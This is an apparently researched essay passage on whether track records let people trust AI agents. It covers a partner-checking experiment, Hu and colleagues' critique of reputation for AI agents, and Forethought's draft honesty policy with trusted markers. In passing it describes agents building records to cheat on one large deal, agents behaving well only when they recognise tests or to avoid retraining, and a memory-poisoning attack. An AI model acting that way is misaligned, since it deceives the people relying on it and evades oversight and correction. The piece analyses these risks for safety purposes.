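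An early failure usually made the models more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it did without memory, even though the scripted agent was right in the next ten games. Opus and GPT-5.1 checked less than they did without memory, but more than they did when the agent never failed. Chen describes this added caution as a general pattern among the more capable models, but Sonnet checked no more than it did when the agent never failed.

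The models also differed in which agents they checked. After the scripted agent failed early on, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at that agent, up from 7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 28%, up from 3%. Opus and Sonnet kept spreading their checks across the team, with about 25% going to the scripted agent.

Trust recovered more slowly than it had first grown, and the recovery depended on when the failures happened. When the scripted agent failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at that agent. When the agent failed in the first and fifth games, Sonnet aimed only 24% at it, even though the second failure was more recent. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that the models carry a brief account of their partner from game to game, and that two failures in a row are easier to summarize as "this agent is unreliable". Alternatively, the three good games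 between the failures may have already restored some trust.

Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most and did worst. Its agents survived 44% of the time in the games with failures, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of their deaths happened because nobody submitted a password. The game penalizes hesitation heavily, so these results don't show that constant checking is a bad policy elsewhere. The samples were also small, with five or ten runs per condition, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic.

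The experiment shows that some models respond to a partner's record of reliability. But the scripted agent had nothing to gain by being wrong, so the experiment can't show whether those models would notice a partner that was reliable only because it was waiting for a better opportunity.

### Does the record belong to the same agent?

The farmer can assume that the miller who wants credit today is the same man who paid last year. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that nobody can assume this continuity of identity with AI agents built on language models, and they identify eight conditions that a reputation system needs.

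1. The agent that people rate continues to exist.
2. Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
3. It deals with others repeatedly.
4. Both it and others remember what happened.
5. Others can observe what it does.
6. A bad reputation costs it something it cares about.
7. Getting a new identity is expensive.
8. Other agents learn from seeing it punished.

For the fifth condition, they cite Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's result that reputation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of knowing someone's reputation exceeds the cost of helping that person divided by the benefit to them. If the farmer gives the miller grain that is worth 4 coins to the farmer and 10 to the miller, that chance has to exceed 40%.

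Hu and colleagues argue that AI agents fail most of these conditions. An agent's operator can replace its underlying model, instructions, tools or memory while its name and ratings stay the same. Changing the instructions alone can make the same model behave very differently. The agent's memory is usually a separate database that others can edit, and Hu and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers planted false memories with a 98% success rate. An operator can also delete an agent with a bad reputation and start an identical one under a new name within seconds. Some researchers have proposed permanent identifiers for agents, like the registration numbers on aircraft. But a changed aircraft needs new certification and shows physical traces of the work, while an agent can change without anyone outside noticing.

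An AI agent can also build a record much faster than a person can. The miller needed nineteen years to keep a thousand promises, but an AI agent could complete a thousand small deals in a few hours and then use that reputation to cheat on one large deal.

Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator responsible solves this problem when an identifiable operator can bear the consequences, as is usually the case today. They expect it to work less well as agents delegate to other agents, and not at all for agents that run without an owner. They conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to AI agents, and recommend monitoring agents as they act and intervening automatically when they break the rules. They also recommend *configuration binding*, which uses cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its exact model, instructions, tools and memory. Any change to these would trigger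 a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation.

Their conclusion is too strong. Configuration binding resets an agent's reputation when the agent changes, which makes sense only if the reputation was informative while the agent stayed the same. Their objections apply to records attached only to a name.

Some of the features they describe even make a record more useful. If a model's weights never change, experience can't make it greedier, and testers can run the same configuration thousands of times. If an agent doesn't care about losing its reputation, it has no selfish reason to resist a temptation of 40 coins, so a thousand kept promises would be better evidence of its honesty than of the miller's. This last point doesn't apply to an agent with long-term aims of its own, which might behave well to avoid retraining or gain access to something.

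Track records also have advantages over questioning. Ordinary work produces them, so they take little extra effort to collect. They record what an agent did, so a consistent false story doesn't help the agent. They come from real cases, so an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test will leave a bad record once it misbehaves in ordinary work. Where new cases resemble old ones, a track record may be all a questioner needs. If the farmer's next trade is just like the last thousand, it doesn't matter to her whether the miller pays out of honesty or self-interest.

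She can use this by limiting the credit she gives him. If she keeps the temptation at or below 40 coins, she stays within the range his record covers. She should raise the limit only in small steps, because each increase tests him at a level where he has no record. For an AI agent, she also needs to know that the configuration is the same and that its record comes from deals as large as the one she is considering. She can't learn either from an average rating. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that about 95% of listings on one large rental platform have ratings close to the maximum, so such ratings do little to distinguish even between people.

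### Why an AI system might doubt a sincere offer

Sometimes the AI system is the one deciding whether to trust. Suppose a developer suspects that a model has aims nobody intended and offers it something in return for revealing them. The model would have to reveal them first and rely on the developer to keep the promise, which puts it in the farmer's position.

The developer's record gives the model good reason for doubt. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) points out that developers routinely put models in invented situations to see how they behave. A model also can't easily tell its developer's staff from customers pretending to be staff. No law protects it from fraud, and its developer has in one way or another selected everything it has seen.

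If developers write 999 invented offers for every sincere one, a model that can't tell them apart should give any particular offer a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sincere. The model would then have good reason to refuse offers that would benefit both sides. Developers could stop testing models with invented situations, but Forethought considers these tests too useful to give up because they help developers find dangerous behaviour and may one day help them understand what AI systems want.

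In 2025, Lukas Finnveden proposed that AI companies instead adopt a public policy on when they will be honest with AI systems. Forethought develops the idea in a May 2026 draft, which it calls a rough research note, for a hypothetical company that would make three main commitments.

- It would reserve a special pair of markers for statements that a model particularly needs to be able to trust, and would not deliberately deceive a model with anything between them.
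- It would make sure that models know about the policy. If a test requires a version that doesn't know about it, the company would not make that version any false offers of cooperation.
- It would aim to compensate AI systems for harm they suffer through helping the company, especially if it had deceived them. To make this possible later, it would keep the weights of every model it deploys, and the records of tests in which it deceived a model.

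The markers would give the model some exploitable structure. If only 1 marked offer in 100 is false, a marked offer is 99% likely to be sincere, however many false offers appear without markers. This depends on keeping misuse rare, so the company would filter the markers out of messages from customers, allow only a few designated staff to use them, and log every use. A compliance officer would review the log and publish a report every quarter. The draft also encourages staff to report violations and promises not to retaliate against those who do.

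The draft allows two exceptions. Training text may contain the markers next to false statements, so that models can learn from real discussions of the policy. Testers may also use the markers to deceive a model that has to withstand every possible input, but only if the company can't filter the markers out and has first trained that model not to rely on them.

The second commitment covers a case that the markers don't. Researchers could convince a model during a test that it belongs to another company with a different policy, and then make it a false offer. If models learned that such tests happen, they would have reason to wonder whether the real policy was part of a test too. But the commitment would also prevent some experiments that might teach researchers a lot about how models respond to offers.

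A written policy is just another promise, so the company would also try to give models evidence that it follows the policy. Training data would include the usage logs and internal discussions where practical, and the company would not remove examples of its own violations. But the company controls the training data and could fake all of this. Forethought thinks advanced models could plausibly tell real discussions from invented ones, but offers no evidence for this.

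Even a genuine record has the same limit as the miller's. A company that has kept its word in a hundred deals that were easy to honor might break it when a deal becomes very hard to honor, or when it no longer expects to need the models' trust. Forethought recommends that any real policy state how firmly the company holds each of its commitments and how it could change them, but its own draft leaves these details out.
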